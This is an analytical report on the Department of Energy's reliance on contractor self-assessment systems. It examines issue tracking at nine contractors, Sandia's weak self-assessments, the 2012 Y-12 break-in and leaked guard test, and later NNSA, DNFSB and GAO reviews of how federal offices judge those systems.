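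Before closing an issue, the person responsible is supposed to confirm that it has been fixed. Contractors kept evidence of this for more than 87 percent of the reviewed issues, but they closed a few significant ones with no evidence or with irrelevant evidence. They closed others before the work was finished, after moving it to another tracking system. Most contractors also demanded extensive paperwork for even the smallest issues, beyond what the department requires. The inspectors thought staff could have spent that time on serious problems.

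### Checking the correction and seeing the pattern

An effectiveness review should determine whether a correction removed the cause of an issue. Contractors typically did the review six months after completing all the actions, which could be more than two years after someone found the issue. If an early action had failed, the failure might go unnoticed until then. Reviewers often checked only that staff had completed the actions or that a similar event had not recurred in the same system. Six months without a rare accident is weak evidence that a correction worked, because an accident that happens once every five years on average has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in any given six months even if the correction did nothing.

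Other federal reviews found the same weakness. In March 2022 the Office of Enterprise Assessments reported that eight weapons and cleanup sites had adequately resolved 29 of 59 earlier emergency management findings. Poor effectiveness reviews contributed to the failure to resolve 21 of the other 30. The Inspector General checked 18 of the office's inspection reports on the Savannah River Site and Los Alamos and found that corrective actions had not fully addressed the problems in nine of them.

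Managers can handle each issue reasonably well and still miss a pattern across many of them. The inspectors found 25 adverse trends in nuclear safety programs that six contractors had not identified or resolved. Contractors tended to leave the search for trends to quality staff, who looked for statistically significant increases in the number of issues. Experts in a subject could spot related problems earlier, but at most of these contractors they did not look for trends.

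Idaho staff had recorded several violations of the safety limits on nuclear facilities, including a two-and-a-half-year failure to do required checks on frequent moves of radioactive material. They corrected individual violations but never entered the continuing pattern as an issue. The laboratory had also known for six years that its drawings and records did not reliably match its equipment, and had a plan to improve them. Because the plan was an improvement initiative rather than an issue, the controls on issues did not apply to it, and new problems of the same kind kept appearing.

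### How many issues contractors report

The nine contractors identified about 80 percent or more of their recorded problems themselves, and inspectors treated this as a sign that the contractors were willing to report problems. The percentage is weak evidence that they found most of their problems. If a contractor records 80 problems and outsiders record another 20, its share is 80 percent whether the site has 110 problems or 1,000.

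The number of reports per person is more informative. The inspectors found that each contractor entered 1,000 to 2,100 issues a year, while a typical nuclear power plant with 600 to 1,000 staff would identify about 12,000. The study does not give the contractors' staff numbers, but Probst (2024), who helped prepare it, gives a range of 7,000 to 15,000 people for the sites in *Significant Strengths and Weaknesses*, a slide presentation to the contractors' association.

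| | Issues a year | Staff | Issues per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear power plant | About 12,000 | 600 to 1,000 | 12 to 20 |
| Each of the nine contractors | 1,000 to 2,100 | 7,000 to 15,000 on site | About 0.07 to 0.3 |

Contractors report between about 0.07 issues per person (1,000 issues among 15,000 people) and 0.3 (2,100 among 7,000). On these figures, staff at a nuclear plant report 40 to 300 times as many issues per person.

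These calculations are rough. Probst gave a range across sites, not a number for each contractor, so the contractor with the fewest issues may not have the most people. Several contractors work at Hanford, so the number of people on site may overstate how many work for any one of them. The issue counts are also uncertain, because the 2022 inspection put Idaho's total at about 2,500 a year, above the study's range, and the Hanford contractor in GAO's 2026 audit exceeded it too. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the gap, since a contractor with 2,100 issues would match a nuclear plant's rate only if it had 175 employees or fewer.

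However, the two groups count different things. Nuclear plant staff enter handwritten corrections to work instructions and single failures to follow a procedure, which many of the department's contractors do not record. A large laboratory also has many office staff and researchers who rarely go near hazardous equipment, while a power plant is one industrial facility. Most of the gap probably comes from the lower threshold for entering an issue at power plants, so it does not mean that contractors miss 39 of every 40 serious problems.

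The lower threshold is useful in itself, though. People who took part in the comparison told the inspectors that it can make workers more familiar and comfortable with the system. It also gives analysts more small events to check for patterns before an accident happens. But someone has to sort the extra entries. A contractor that already leaves issues in draft for a year would probably do badly with ten times as many, unless it also copied the plants' quick handling of minor issues. For a safety glasses violation, for example, a nuclear plant may record only what happened and that someone spoke to the worker, who then put the glasses on.

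### Sandia's managers assess themselves

*Integrated Safety Management at Sandia National Laboratories* (2012), an audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, shows how poorly managers can do when they look for problems in their own departments. Sandia, a weapons laboratory, then had nearly 8,500 employees and was run by a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin. Auditors examined 240 self-assessments that line managers had done since 2006. The managers were supposed to check whether their staff identified hazards, controlled them and learned from completed work.

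Only 3 of the 240 reported a "significant" finding, one that needed a formal corrective action plan. The department had found weaknesses of this kind in 1997, 2003, 2005 and 2008, and found similar ones in 2011. In 2010 Sandia's own safety organization assessed 23 line organizations and found 46 weaknesses. Seven months earlier, the managers of those organizations had found 2. The safety organization also found that 61 percent of the line organizations it assessed had not identified and controlled hazards as required.

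The auditors blamed inadequate tools and training. The managers' checklist had a single question on hazard analysis and no criteria for answering it. The safety organization used seven criteria, and its assessors read work documents, interviewed planners, watched jobs and sat in on hazard analysis meetings. Sandia had created three online courses on self-assessment after the department's 2008 findings but did not require managers to take them. At least 250 managers were supposed to assess their own organizations, and 45 had taken the training.

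Managers also had little reason to look harder for problems. The auditors reviewed the performance evaluations of 10 managers whose organizations had known safety weaknesses, and 8 of the evaluations did not mention problems in correcting those weaknesses. One omitted 11 weaknesses in an organization that did hazardous work. In a 2010 draft report, Sandia's safety staff had named the problem with self-assessment as a main reason for the failures. A Sandia official told the auditors that the laboratory removed this finding because managers' assessments were outside the safety organization's responsibility.

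The auditors' explanation is plausible but incomplete. The safety staff found 46 weaknesses and the managers found 2, but the safety staff had both better tools and independence from the work they assessed, so it is unclear from these counts how much each advantage mattered. Even a trained manager with a good checklist might be reluctant to write down faults in his or her own department. The result does support having independent assessors inside the company, because Sandia's assurance system found the 46 weaknesses through people who did not answer to the managers they were checking.

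In 2010 several workers at a Sandia waste facility were potentially exposed to beryllium, a toxic metal. The investigators Sandia appointed concluded that managers' self-assessments there had not been rigorous enough to find weaknesses. Two lithium accidents followed in 2011, one of which injured a worker. In 2010 the federal site office had also begun to rely more on Sandia's assurance system to oversee its non-nuclear and medium-risk work, although the system's self-assessments missed most of the problems that Sandia's own safety staff could find.

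NNSA, which oversees Sandia, generally agreed with the auditors. In March 2012, two months before the audit report, NNSA had rated Sandia's assurance system as only partially meeting expectations, partly because its assessments were inconsistent. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013), NNSA recommended training staff in the assessment tools and then reviewing whether new tools worked. Sandia planned to finish both by February 2013.

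### What worked at other contractors

The 2024 study also describes 18 best practices, some of which address the weaknesses at Sandia. UT-Battelle, the science contractor at Oak Ridge, reviewed a sample of its own issues every two years using the inspectors' methods, and looked for faults that inspectors had found at other sites. Inspectors found that UT-Battelle had resolved and documented on time nearly all the issues they reviewed, even though the Office of Science clause in its contract does not require timely correction.

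Savannah River Nuclear Solutions reviewed 5 percent of the issues it closed each quarter, and the federal field office checked the results independently. The company also had an independent team score at least half of its causal analyses each month. A field office that rechecks a small sample learns both how the contractor is doing and whether the contractor's own checks are accurate. Such rechecking is probably the most useful of the 18 practices for a regulator that depends on self-assessment.

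Other contractors tried to get workers to report more problems or tried to analyze those problems more thoroughly. At Hanford's waste tanks, Washington River Protection Solutions rewarded employees for a "Good Catch". If an employee who reported an issue asked to be contacted, the responsible manager had to do so within seven days. Its workers identified more issues than workers at other sites did. The Nevada contractor deliberately ranked more issues as significant so that staff would look for their causes. At Y-12, the contractor set expected times for causal analysis, from an hour or two for a minor issue to a week or more for a complex one.

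The inspectors credited these practices with better results but did not test them by comparing otherwise similar sites. A contractor could do well at one step and badly at another. Livermore checked its rankings about every two years and ranked issues more accurately than most of the others, yet inspectors faulted its handling of 65 of 100 fire protection issues.

Each of the nine sites made corrections in response to its own inspection. The inspectors also recommended that the department revise Order 226.1B to require contractors to identify the causes of issues and to define which findings are of "higher significance". They wanted the Office of Science to add a timeliness requirement to its clause. In May 2024 the department sent all its sites a notice about the study. It advised them, without requiring a reply, to enter more minor issues, train all staff in handling them and tell senior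 managers about any issue more than two years old (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024).

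## Two failures under the system: the Y-12 break-in of 2012 and the waste-drum release of 2014

Three peace activists broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on July 28, 2012. Thirteen months earlier, NNSA had reviewed the plant's contractor assurance system and concluded that it fully met expectations.

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for the weapons stockpile. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had long had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country. B&W Y-12, the management and operating contractor, looked after the alarms and cameras, and WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA.

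### The affirmation and the quarterly reports

In February 2011 NNSA set up a process called affirmation, in which its reviewers judged whether a contractor's assurance system met the agency's expectations. The process was meant to ensure that NNSA could use each system to oversee the contractor effectively and efficiently. The DOE Office of Inspector General, which audited these efforts in 2011 and 2012, reported that NNSA affirmed Y-12's system in June 2011 as fully meeting expectations. Los Alamos had not yet developed its system far enough for NNSA to affirm it. NNSA hoped to have effective systems at all its sites by the end of fiscal 2013, but by December 2012 an official expected this to take until 2014.

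The reviewers at Y-12 did recommend that the contractor monitor more closely whether changes based on lessons learned and managers' experience were improving operations. The Inspector General later argued that if Y-12 had applied this advice to its backlog of security repairs, it might have reduced a major cause of the break-in. This argument draws a lot from a general recommendation, and a contractor that had just received the best available result had little reason to treat it as urgent.

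NNSA's site office at Y-12 also sent quarterly reports on the plant's security to the Chief of Defense Nuclear Security, the headquarters official in charge of security. From at least 2010, the reports described the alarms, cameras and guards as performing well. Senior NNSA officials told the Inspector General that the site office based these reports on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then relied on the reports when it rated the contractors' security work highly.

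A headquarters official reading the quarterly reports and the ratings would have seen two favorable federal judgments. Both were based largely on the contractors' self-assessments, so neither independently confirmed the other.

At a hearing on the break-in, Representative Loretta Sanchez said that NNSA had rated B&W Y-12's security work "excellent" for fiscal 2011, which contributed to a $51 million incentive fee. She also said that the contractor had drafted the evaluation and NNSA officials had merely reviewed it (House Armed Services Committee, *Y-12 Intrusion*, hearing record, 2013).

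### The break-in

The activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, arrived at about 4:30 in the morning and cut through three fences to reach the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, which stores the uranium. Alarms went off and the guards noticed them at once, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

An officer stationed inside the building, next to where the intruders got in, checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. Site procedures allowed this only if guards had locked the camera in position. The camera showed the intruders, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the viewing glass. When the intruders beat on the outside wall with a hammer, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The officers said maintenance workers often turned up at night unannounced, but plant officials told the Inspector General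 that they had a process for approving such work. He could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to reach the building took a cell phone call in his vehicle and noticed the intruders only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not secure the area and let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived. By then they had defaced the wall with spray paint and human blood. They did not get inside. Deputy Secretary of Energy Daniel Poneman later told Congress that further barriers and armed forces still protected the uranium.

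An assurance system can show managers how well guards respond to alarms, though it cannot stop a guard from missing something on a screen. At Y-12, the contractors' self-assessments had given NNSA a favorable picture of both the guards and the equipment.

### What the site already knew

Contractor and federal officials at Y-12 received a daily report of all security equipment that was broken or working badly, and they knew about a large backlog of repairs. A fixed camera covering the area where the intruders got in had been out of service for about six months.

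Camera repairs at Y-12 were slow partly because the plant classed cameras as "security significant" rather than critical, which allowed the repairs to wait. Pantex, another NNSA weapons plant, classed its cameras as critical. The department required contractors to start repairs of critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said critical repairs had to be finished in 5 to 10 days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal.

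While a device was out of service, the site relied on a compensatory measure, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded there. This can be reasonable for one broken camera. If eight cameras fail, the same few officers may have to check eight places, and listing each outage separately does not show whether they can. Neither the contractor nor the federal staff assessed how the outages together affected the security of a building or an area.

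False alarms, which Sanchez put at hundreds a day, added to the officers' work. A senior NNSA security official thought that these alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures may have made the officers complacent.

The site also had fewer guards on patrol. NNSA told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for reduced security funding, and WSI-Oak Ridge responded by ending nightly interior patrols and reducing roving ones. B&W Y-12 had moved maintenance workers from repairs to installing new technology under an $85 million security improvement program, so the repair backlog grew. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), a trade-press account of a heavily redacted federal inspection report, adds that NNSA headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians although Y-12 officials had asked for more. Y-12 was therefore relying more on people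 to make up for broken equipment, with fewer people available.

WSI-Oak Ridge had raised many concerns about the new equipment and in some cases recommended delaying it. A working group from both contractors identified issues that it considered significant for security and in need of resolution. The project manager decided that many of them did not affect the protection of the site's nuclear materials and treated them as enhancements to deal with later. The manager could not tell the Inspector General how many had been addressed by the time of the break-in. Contractors at other sites made a similar mistake when they logged violations as optional improvements, though at Y-12 the working group had at least put the concerns on record.

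One important fault had not been recorded. A feature on one of the security devices had stopped working, and neither security nor maintenance staff knew when. When they tested a device, they checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. The Inspector General thought that this feature, if it had been working, would probably have led to the intruders' detection as soon as they entered the security zone.

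### "Eyes on, hands off"

Federal officials at Y-12 told the Inspector General that they could no longer intervene after NNSA introduced its contractor assurance system. They thought that if the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place, they could not make it complete the repair. One official said they were told to focus on whether the contractor accomplished the mission and not to evaluate how, an approach that officials at the site called "eyes on, hands off."

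Sandra Finan, an Air Force brigadier general who reviewed NNSA's security oversight after the break-in, explained the phrase at a second hearing. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), she said that NNSA's security staff had come to believe that they could watch the contractor work but not direct it, and that in many cases they could not interact with it during the work. The contractor also chose the scenarios on which it was evaluated. Finan thought that federal officials should devise those scenarios and watch the contractor carry them out. A contractor that picks its own scenarios can leave out situations its guards handle badly, even unintentionally.

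Order 226.1B did not forbid intervention, and it required field offices to do their own assessments. NNSA had also said that it would keep transactional oversight for nuclear and high-hazard activities such as those at Y-12.

However, the officials' belief had some basis. Neile Miller, NNSA's principal deputy administrator, told the House Armed Services Committee in a written answer that the local version of NNSA's directives let the contractor decide how urgently to repair the cameras and whether a compensatory measure was acceptable. At Pantex, by contrast, compensatory measures needed federal approval. Poneman wrote that the government had delegated too much of its authority to accept risk, and he blamed inappropriate or ambiguous wording in NNSA's policies.

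So the staff at Y-12 were wrong about assurance systems in general but had some reason to think that these decisions belonged to the contractor. They could still have told headquarters plainly that the backlog was growing. The Inspector General found that information important to Y-12's security did not reach NNSA's senior managers.

Miller also wrote that site officials failed to act because they "lacked perspective" on how broken cameras and too many compensatory measures would affect the whole security system. If she was right, telling them that they had the power to intervene would not have been enough, because they would not have known when to use it. The evidence supports both explanations. Officials said that they felt unable to act, but they also never analyzed their daily list of broken equipment as a whole, which they could have done without any authority over the contractor.

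### The contractors' failures and the overseers' failures

Better testing would have found the broken feature that the contractors' self-assessments missed. The backlog was a different problem, because the contractor recorded the broken equipment every day but had not worked out what it meant for security, and its favorable self-assessments did not reflect it. Poneman wrote that both contractors' self-assessments generally gave more information about the status of processes than about how well security worked "on the ground." For example, a contractor can correctly report that it has reviewed every broken camera and assigned a compensatory measure to each, even if an intruder could still get through.

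The overseers also failed to use evidence they already had against the favorable reports. The site office received the daily list of broken equipment while it sent headquarters quarterly reports that described the security systems as performing well. Its staff could have noticed the conflict by comparing the two, without inspecting anything.

They also did little testing of their own. Gregory Friedman, the Inspector General, told the House Armed Services Committee in a written answer that the site's federal reviews of security could not be considered "in-depth." The reviews consisted mainly of reading documents the contractor had prepared or shadowing its staff during self-assessments. Finan's group likewise concluded that NNSA relied overwhelmingly on reviewing contractors' data instead of assessing performance.

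Headquarters was in a weaker position because it depended on the site office. ExchangeMonitor reported that the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security, which then did its independent inspections, had concluded that weak oversight and assurance had "essentially blinded NNSA senior management." Poneman told the second hearing that if NNSA's leaders had seen the problems in advance, they would have replaced all 62 cameras. But headquarters had set up the reporting arrangement and recommended cutting the technicians who maintained the alarms.

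Sanchez, citing the Washington Post, told the first hearing that the department's independent inspectors had found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12 two years before the break-in. If so, they had found problems that the quarterly reports left out, and NNSA did not change its opinion of the contractors in response.

In May 2012 an independent review by the same office gave NNSA some reassurance, finding that the site's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. NNSA pointed this out to the Inspector General, who did not dispute it but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system. The alarms did go off on July 28, so the review was probably right about what it tested, but it could not show whether the cameras worked or the guards would respond.

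In August 2012 the Inspector General concluded that the break-in reflected "multiple system failures on several levels" and that neither the contractors' governance nor federal oversight had corrected the early problems. He made eight recommendations, including periodically reviewing the contractors' security performance in depth at the federal level, checking whether the information contractors supplied was accurate and complete, and clarifying the field office's authority. NNSA agreed to carry out the recommendations.

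### The test that reached the people it was meant to test

The independent inspectors went to Y-12 on August 27, 2012, a month after the break-in, for a full security inspection that included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, the night before the test, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test got there. The inspectors had emailed it, with its answers, to B&W Y-12 and NNSA's field office and asked them to check it for accuracy. They encrypted the email and sent it only to "Trusted Agents," people the department trusts with the details of a test before it happens. The B&W recipient forwarded it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, who passed it to two other officers. None of the three was a Trusted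 Agent, and one of the two officers sent back comments.

The next day, the officer who had commented mentioned the questions at a daily planning meeting and emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. He warned in the email that it would be a bad idea for a guard to be holding the questions during an audit. At least two captains passed the questions on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

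Guard supervisors said nobody had meant to cheat and they had not noticed the heading identifying the document as a test. The Inspector General had no direct evidence of cheating but did not find these accounts credible. WSI-Oak Ridge later fired the officer because it believed he had been less than truthful about two versions of his email, one of which lacked the warning about audits.

The inspectors said they had sent the test to the contractor because federal security staff at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to comment on such tests. They also cited the "eyes on, hands off" approach as a reason for giving test materials to contractors. The federal official at Y-12 who received the test told investigators that commenting on it was not his role.

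NNSA denied that its system of contractor governance had contributed and blamed a contractor official's abuse of the Trusted Agent arrangement. The Inspector General accepted that the contractor had broken down on this point but kept his recommendation that NNSA clarify the authority and responsibilities of its overseers. I would divide the blame in much the same way: the contractor's staff spread the test after receiving it, while the government had left itself without anyone at the site who could check 

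the questions instead.

A B&W official said he had handled test questions the same way at another high-security site, so guards there may also have seen their tests in advance. An inspection cannot independently check a contractor's self-assessment if the contractor has already seen the answers.

### The wider audit and the Nevada site

In February 2013 the DOE Office of Inspector General published its audit of assurance systems across NNSA. The office concluded that after at least five years of effort, NNSA and its contractors still did not have fully functional and effective systems, and it cited the break-in at Y-12 and the weak self-assessments at Sandia. An NNSA headquarters official had told the auditors that the systems at both sites were considered "highly performing," although NNSA had found that Sandia's only partially met expectations.

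The auditors also reviewed the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, which National Security Technologies then ran. They found no material problems with its assurance system. This suggests that a weapons contractor could run such a system acceptably under the same policy, but the auditors did not explain what Nevada did differently. Y-12's system had also appeared sound before the break-in, and the auditors cautioned that their limited review might not have found every weakness.

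In *Nuclear Security*, his testimony for the second hearing, Friedman (2013) said that NNSA's reliance on contractors to find and correct their own weaknesses "may be unjustified absent more intense Federal validation." The audit describes the goals of assurance systems, such as less duplicate inspection, as laudable, and it suggests improving the systems rather than abandoning them. Its suggestions include clearer roles for federal and contractor staff, better communication between the sites and senior managers, and a requirement for effective self-assessments. NNSA generally agreed.

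### What NNSA changed

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and began repairing them, though one repaired camera failed again within days. NNSA put the guards under B&W Y-12's contract so that one company was responsible for all security. The department later ended the guard company's contract and chose a new contractor to run the plant. It removed several senior federal and contractor officials from their posts, but the committee's chairman complained in February 2013 that only a few guards had been fired.

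The department also changed its oversight. Miller and Poneman wrote that NNSA would stop substituting its own security policies for the department's requirements. Headquarters security staff, who did not work alongside the contractor every day, would assess performance at the sites. Secretary of Energy Steven Chu ordered the independent inspectors to run more tests with little or no notice and to inspect every site that held the most sensitive nuclear material.

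The written answers from the House Armed Services Committee's second hearing also describe a model in which federal assessors check the contractor's self-assessments directly. If they find a problem that the contractor's assessors missed, the miss itself automatically counts as a significant finding. The contractor would then have a reason to look harder, because a missed problem would be recorded as a failure of its assurance system.

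Poneman still defended assurance systems. He argued that federal officials could compare a contractor's data with their own assessments, and use a reliable system to concentrate their staff on high-risk subjects such as nuclear safety and security. The comparison is important to his argument, but at Y-12 the federal staff had few results of their own to compare, and they were relying on the contractor for security.

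### The waste-drum release

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the department's underground repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter used as an absorbent, and the mixture reacted and heated up.

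Los Alamos National Security ran the laboratory for NNSA, and Nuclear Waste Partnership ran the repository for Environmental Management. The department's accident investigators faulted both contractors' assurance systems and the federal oversight of both.

Unlike at Y-12, NNSA had not been satisfied with the assurance system at Los Alamos. A year before the release, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the system was still too immature for NNSA to affirm. The repository also received its drums sealed, so its contractor could not have found the dangerous mixture by assessing its own work underground. The repository depended on Los Alamos to pack the waste safely and describe it correctly, and on federal officials in two program offices to check that Los Alamos did.

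## How the department judges whether a system can be relied on

Under Order 226.1B, federal officials must judge whether a contractor's assurance system is effective before they tailor their inspections to it. They may miss a serious problem if they trust a weak system, but distrusting a sound one will send scarce inspectors to look for faults the contractor would have found anyway.

A baseline of federal inspections applies however the department judges a laboratory's assurance system. The department's guidance also provides for supplemental oversight when performance declines and reactive oversight after a particular event. Officials have the most discretion to act on their opinion of the assurance system when they decide how much oversight to add to the baseline.

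The department has no common test for whether an assurance system can be relied on. In 2011, the department's directives began to emphasize reliance on these systems and to offer managers guidance instead of specific oversight requirements (Probst 2024, *Targeted Assessment of Field Elements' Oversight and Evaluations of Contractor Assurance System*). Each program and field office has since had to work out much of the method for itself.

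### NNSA's framework

NNSA tried to set out a method in February 2011, in the same policy that created the affirmation process. For each kind of work at a site, officials were to assess three things:

- the risk that something would go wrong and harm people, the environment or the mission
- the maturity of the assurance system, meaning how much confidence they had in the contractor's information and in its ability to find and fix its own weaknesses
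- the contractor's past performance in that kind of work

Officials would use the results to decide how far to rely on the contractor's system and how much of the contractor's work to inspect directly. For purchasing at a site with a mature system and a good record, they might mostly read the contractor's reports. For nuclear safety and security, NNSA meant to keep inspecting directly even if the system was mature.

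According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015), headquarters never explained how to carry out the second and third assessments. It gave some guidance on risk, mainly for safety, security and large construction projects, but none on deciding when a system was mature enough for its data to be reliable. NNSA had also left two chapters of the policy as placeholders, and as of early 2015 it had no timetable for writing them. Officials blamed the delay partly on a 15-month period in which NNSA had three acting administrators and no confirmed one.

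All seven NNSA field offices responded to a GAO survey in the spring of 2014. Five said they had complete procedures for assessing the maturity of an assurance system, but the procedures differed. Two of the five had only flowcharts or general descriptions, with no rating scale. A third office rated systems from "exceeds expectations" down to "inadequate." Another judged whether each element fully met, partly met or did not meet expectations, separately for implementation and effectiveness, and its officials could also rate their confidence in each area of work.

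One of the remaining two offices left the contractor to assess the maturity of its own system, so the contractor both assessed its own work and judged how far the government could trust that assessment.

Some variation is reasonable, because a plant that makes nonnuclear parts has different hazards from a plutonium laboratory. But an official at headquarters could not tell from these ratings whether one contractor's system was better than another's or one office just graded more strictly. Much of the information that program officials at headquarters received also came through the field offices. A senior official in the weapons stockpile program told GAO that he did not know whether his data came from contractors or federal staff, or what anyone had done to check it.

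All seven offices reported relying heavily on assurance systems to oversee business operations, which fits NNSA's framework. Three also relied on them significantly for security, two years after the Y-12 break-in. Their reliance on the systems for security may not have broken the policy, because GAO asked about security as a whole, not only the high-hazard parts.

### Relying on the system because staff are short

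The prospect of having fewer staff also gave field offices a reason to rely on assurance systems, regardless of how good the systems were. In 2013 NNSA considered having its field offices share some technical specialists, and each office analyzed what would happen if it had fewer staff. All seven wrote that they would rely more on information from the contractors' systems. Four said they would consider the risk of the work. None mentioned the maturity of the system or the contractor's past performance, although NNSA had told them to weigh both.

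In January 2013 the Los Alamos field office reported that it had too few people for the oversight it had identified as necessary, and that it was partly making up for this by relying more on the assurance system. NNSA had not yet found that system developed enough to affirm. The office's report did not indicate that any analysis of risk, maturity or past performance supported the change.

NNSA had expected assurance systems to let it reduce its staff. But when GAO asked why staff numbers had fallen, only two of the seven offices attributed any of the decline to being able to rely on the systems. The others cited hiring freezes, budget limits and people leaving, so most offices came to rely on the systems after their staff had already shrunk.

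### What became of GAO's recommendations

NNSA had also lost its check on the field offices' judgments, the affirmation review. It had completed these reviews at Sandia, Nevada and Y-12, and all three contractors passed. After the break-in at Y-12, NNSA decided that its reviewers had focused too much on whether a system existed and covered the required attributes, and too little on whether it worked. It dropped the reviews and began a project to evaluate effectiveness instead, but never finished it. Officials at one field office told GAO that preparing for an affirmation review had pushed them to document their procedures and train their staff, and that they lost this incentive when the reviews ended.

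GAO made five recommendations to NNSA in 2015, and NNSA agreed with all of them. They covered guidance on judging assurance systems, consistent field office procedures, a new review of the field offices' oversight, the use of contractors' data in performance evaluations, and a study of staffing needs.

GAO now lists all five recommendations as implemented. By October 2019 the field offices had generally adopted new procedures, and NNSA had replaced affirmation with peer reviews, starting with Nevada and Livermore in 2017. The guidance on judging maturity, risk and past performance took the longest. NNSA revised its policy in 2016 and 2019, but GAO was not satisfied until the December 2024 version, more than nine years after it had asked for the guidance.

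GAO closed the recommendations on the basis of new policies, procedures and studies. It does not report that field offices now judge assurance systems more accurately, which would be harder to establish. The recommendations applied only to NNSA, so the offices that oversee cleanup or science laboratories had no duty to act on them.

### The Safety Board's staff review

Before NNSA finished that guidance, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) examined federal safety oversight at weapons and cleanup sites. They looked at how federal offices evaluated the contractors' assurance systems, but did not inspect the systems themselves. DNFSB's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) concluded that the department relied on these systems without enough documented evidence that they were reliable.

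The staff wanted officials to ask whether procedures worked, as well as whether the contractor or the federal office had followed the rules. For example, an office complies with the order if it has a procedure for ranking and correcting problems. To test that procedure, a reviewer could measure how long the office takes to close high-risk issues and how often corrected problems come back. The reviewer also needs a threshold, because a count of findings open for more than 180 days is of little use until the office has decided how many are too many.

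The federal offices had different parts of such a test, and most had no threshold:

| Field office | Kind of site | What DNFSB's staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Management, Los Alamos | Cleanup | No criteria for reviewing effectiveness in its procedures |
| NNSA, Los Alamos | Weapons laboratory | A list of attributes to consider, but no measurable criteria |
| Carlsbad | Waste repository | Five criteria, but no documented reviews that used them |
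| NNSA Production Office, Y-12 | Weapons plant | A numerical score that it used to set the amount of federal oversight |

The Production Office had the most developed method. It scored the assurance system at Y-12 on a scale from 1 to 30, where 30 was the least effective, and added the score to its planning for every other subject it oversaw. A worse score meant more federal inspection of everything from fire protection to radiation safety. At the time of the review, the score was 28.

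This is close to what the order describes, and the office deserves credit for giving such a low score, since NNSA had affirmed an earlier contractor's system at the same plant. But DNFSB's staff questioned whether the office had enough people for the extra inspections. In May 2022 it had filled 83 percent of its positions at Y-12 for facility representatives, the federal staff who follow daily operations in nuclear facilities, and only 33 percent of the positions had a fully qualified person. Like the other offices, it listed greater reliance on contractor assurance among its ways of coping with a shortage, which at Y-12 would have meant relying more on a system it had rated near the bottom of its scale.

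Inspectors from Enterprise Assessments reviewed Y-12 later in 2022 and reported several strengths in how the contractor managed its issues, including four best practices, along with weaknesses in training. The contractor may have improved by then, or the inspectors may have looked at a stronger part of the system than the field office did. Without shared criteria, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

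The DNFSB review also found conclusions that did not clearly follow from the evidence. In 2021 NNSA's own reviewers concluded that headquarters offices were carrying out their nuclear safety responsibilities effectively, although two of the five subjects they examined did not meet expectations. The reviewers did not explain how many subjects an office could fail and still be judged effective overall.

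The department requires periodic reviews of effectiveness but does not specify how often. Carlsbad and NNSA's Los Alamos office could not produce documented evaluations of their contractors' systems for some years.

### The department's reply

DOE (2023) responded to the Board's findings in April 2023, eight months after the Board sent them. It maintained that its oversight processes were adequate and that flexible policies let officials direct their efforts according to risk and performance. It also agreed to develop criteria for judging assurance systems, "including possible quantitative effectiveness thresholds."

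The department planned to build these criteria from two tools created by EFCOG, the contractors' association. DNFSB's staff had called them good tools, but neither sets a threshold. Contractors know these systems well, so their advice is useful. But the threshold is the part the department most needs to set itself, because contractors have an interest in how high it is.

Environmental Management explained that it asks its field offices every two years to declare whether their own and their contractors' systems are effective, but does not prescribe how they should decide. It had considered a comprehensive review every two years but preferred continuous monitoring. It conceded that this led to differences between sites and recognized the benefit of common criteria. In January 2026, nearly three years later, its headquarters officials told GAO that they did not know of any concrete action to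 develop such criteria.

### GAO's 2026 audit of three cleanup contracts

GAO tested those declarations in an audit begun in October 2024 and published in August 2026. It chose three contracts from Environmental Management's list of major contracts, compared the declarations with other records, interviewed federal officials and the contractors, and visited the Idaho site.

| Site | Cleanup contractor | Contract value, November 2024 | Field office's conclusion for 2021 and 2022 | Field office positions vacant, end of fiscal 2025 |
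|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Central Plateau Cleanup Company | $10 billion | Effective | 46 percent |
| Idaho | Idaho Environmental Coalition | About $6.4 billion | Effective | 38 percent |
| Los Alamos | Newport News Nuclear BWXT-Los Alamos (N3B) | About $2.1 billion | No determination | 62 percent |

These companies are cleanup contractors and do not operate the laboratories at Idaho and Los Alamos. GAO did not choose the contracts as a representative sample, so its findings cannot show how common these problems are at other cleanup sites.

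The declarations were the most recent available during the audit, but some of GAO's evidence comes from 2023 to 2025. A problem in 2025 does not prove that a system was ineffective in 2022. The declarations themselves are stronger evidence, since they contained no definition of effectiveness, no criteria and little support for their conclusions.

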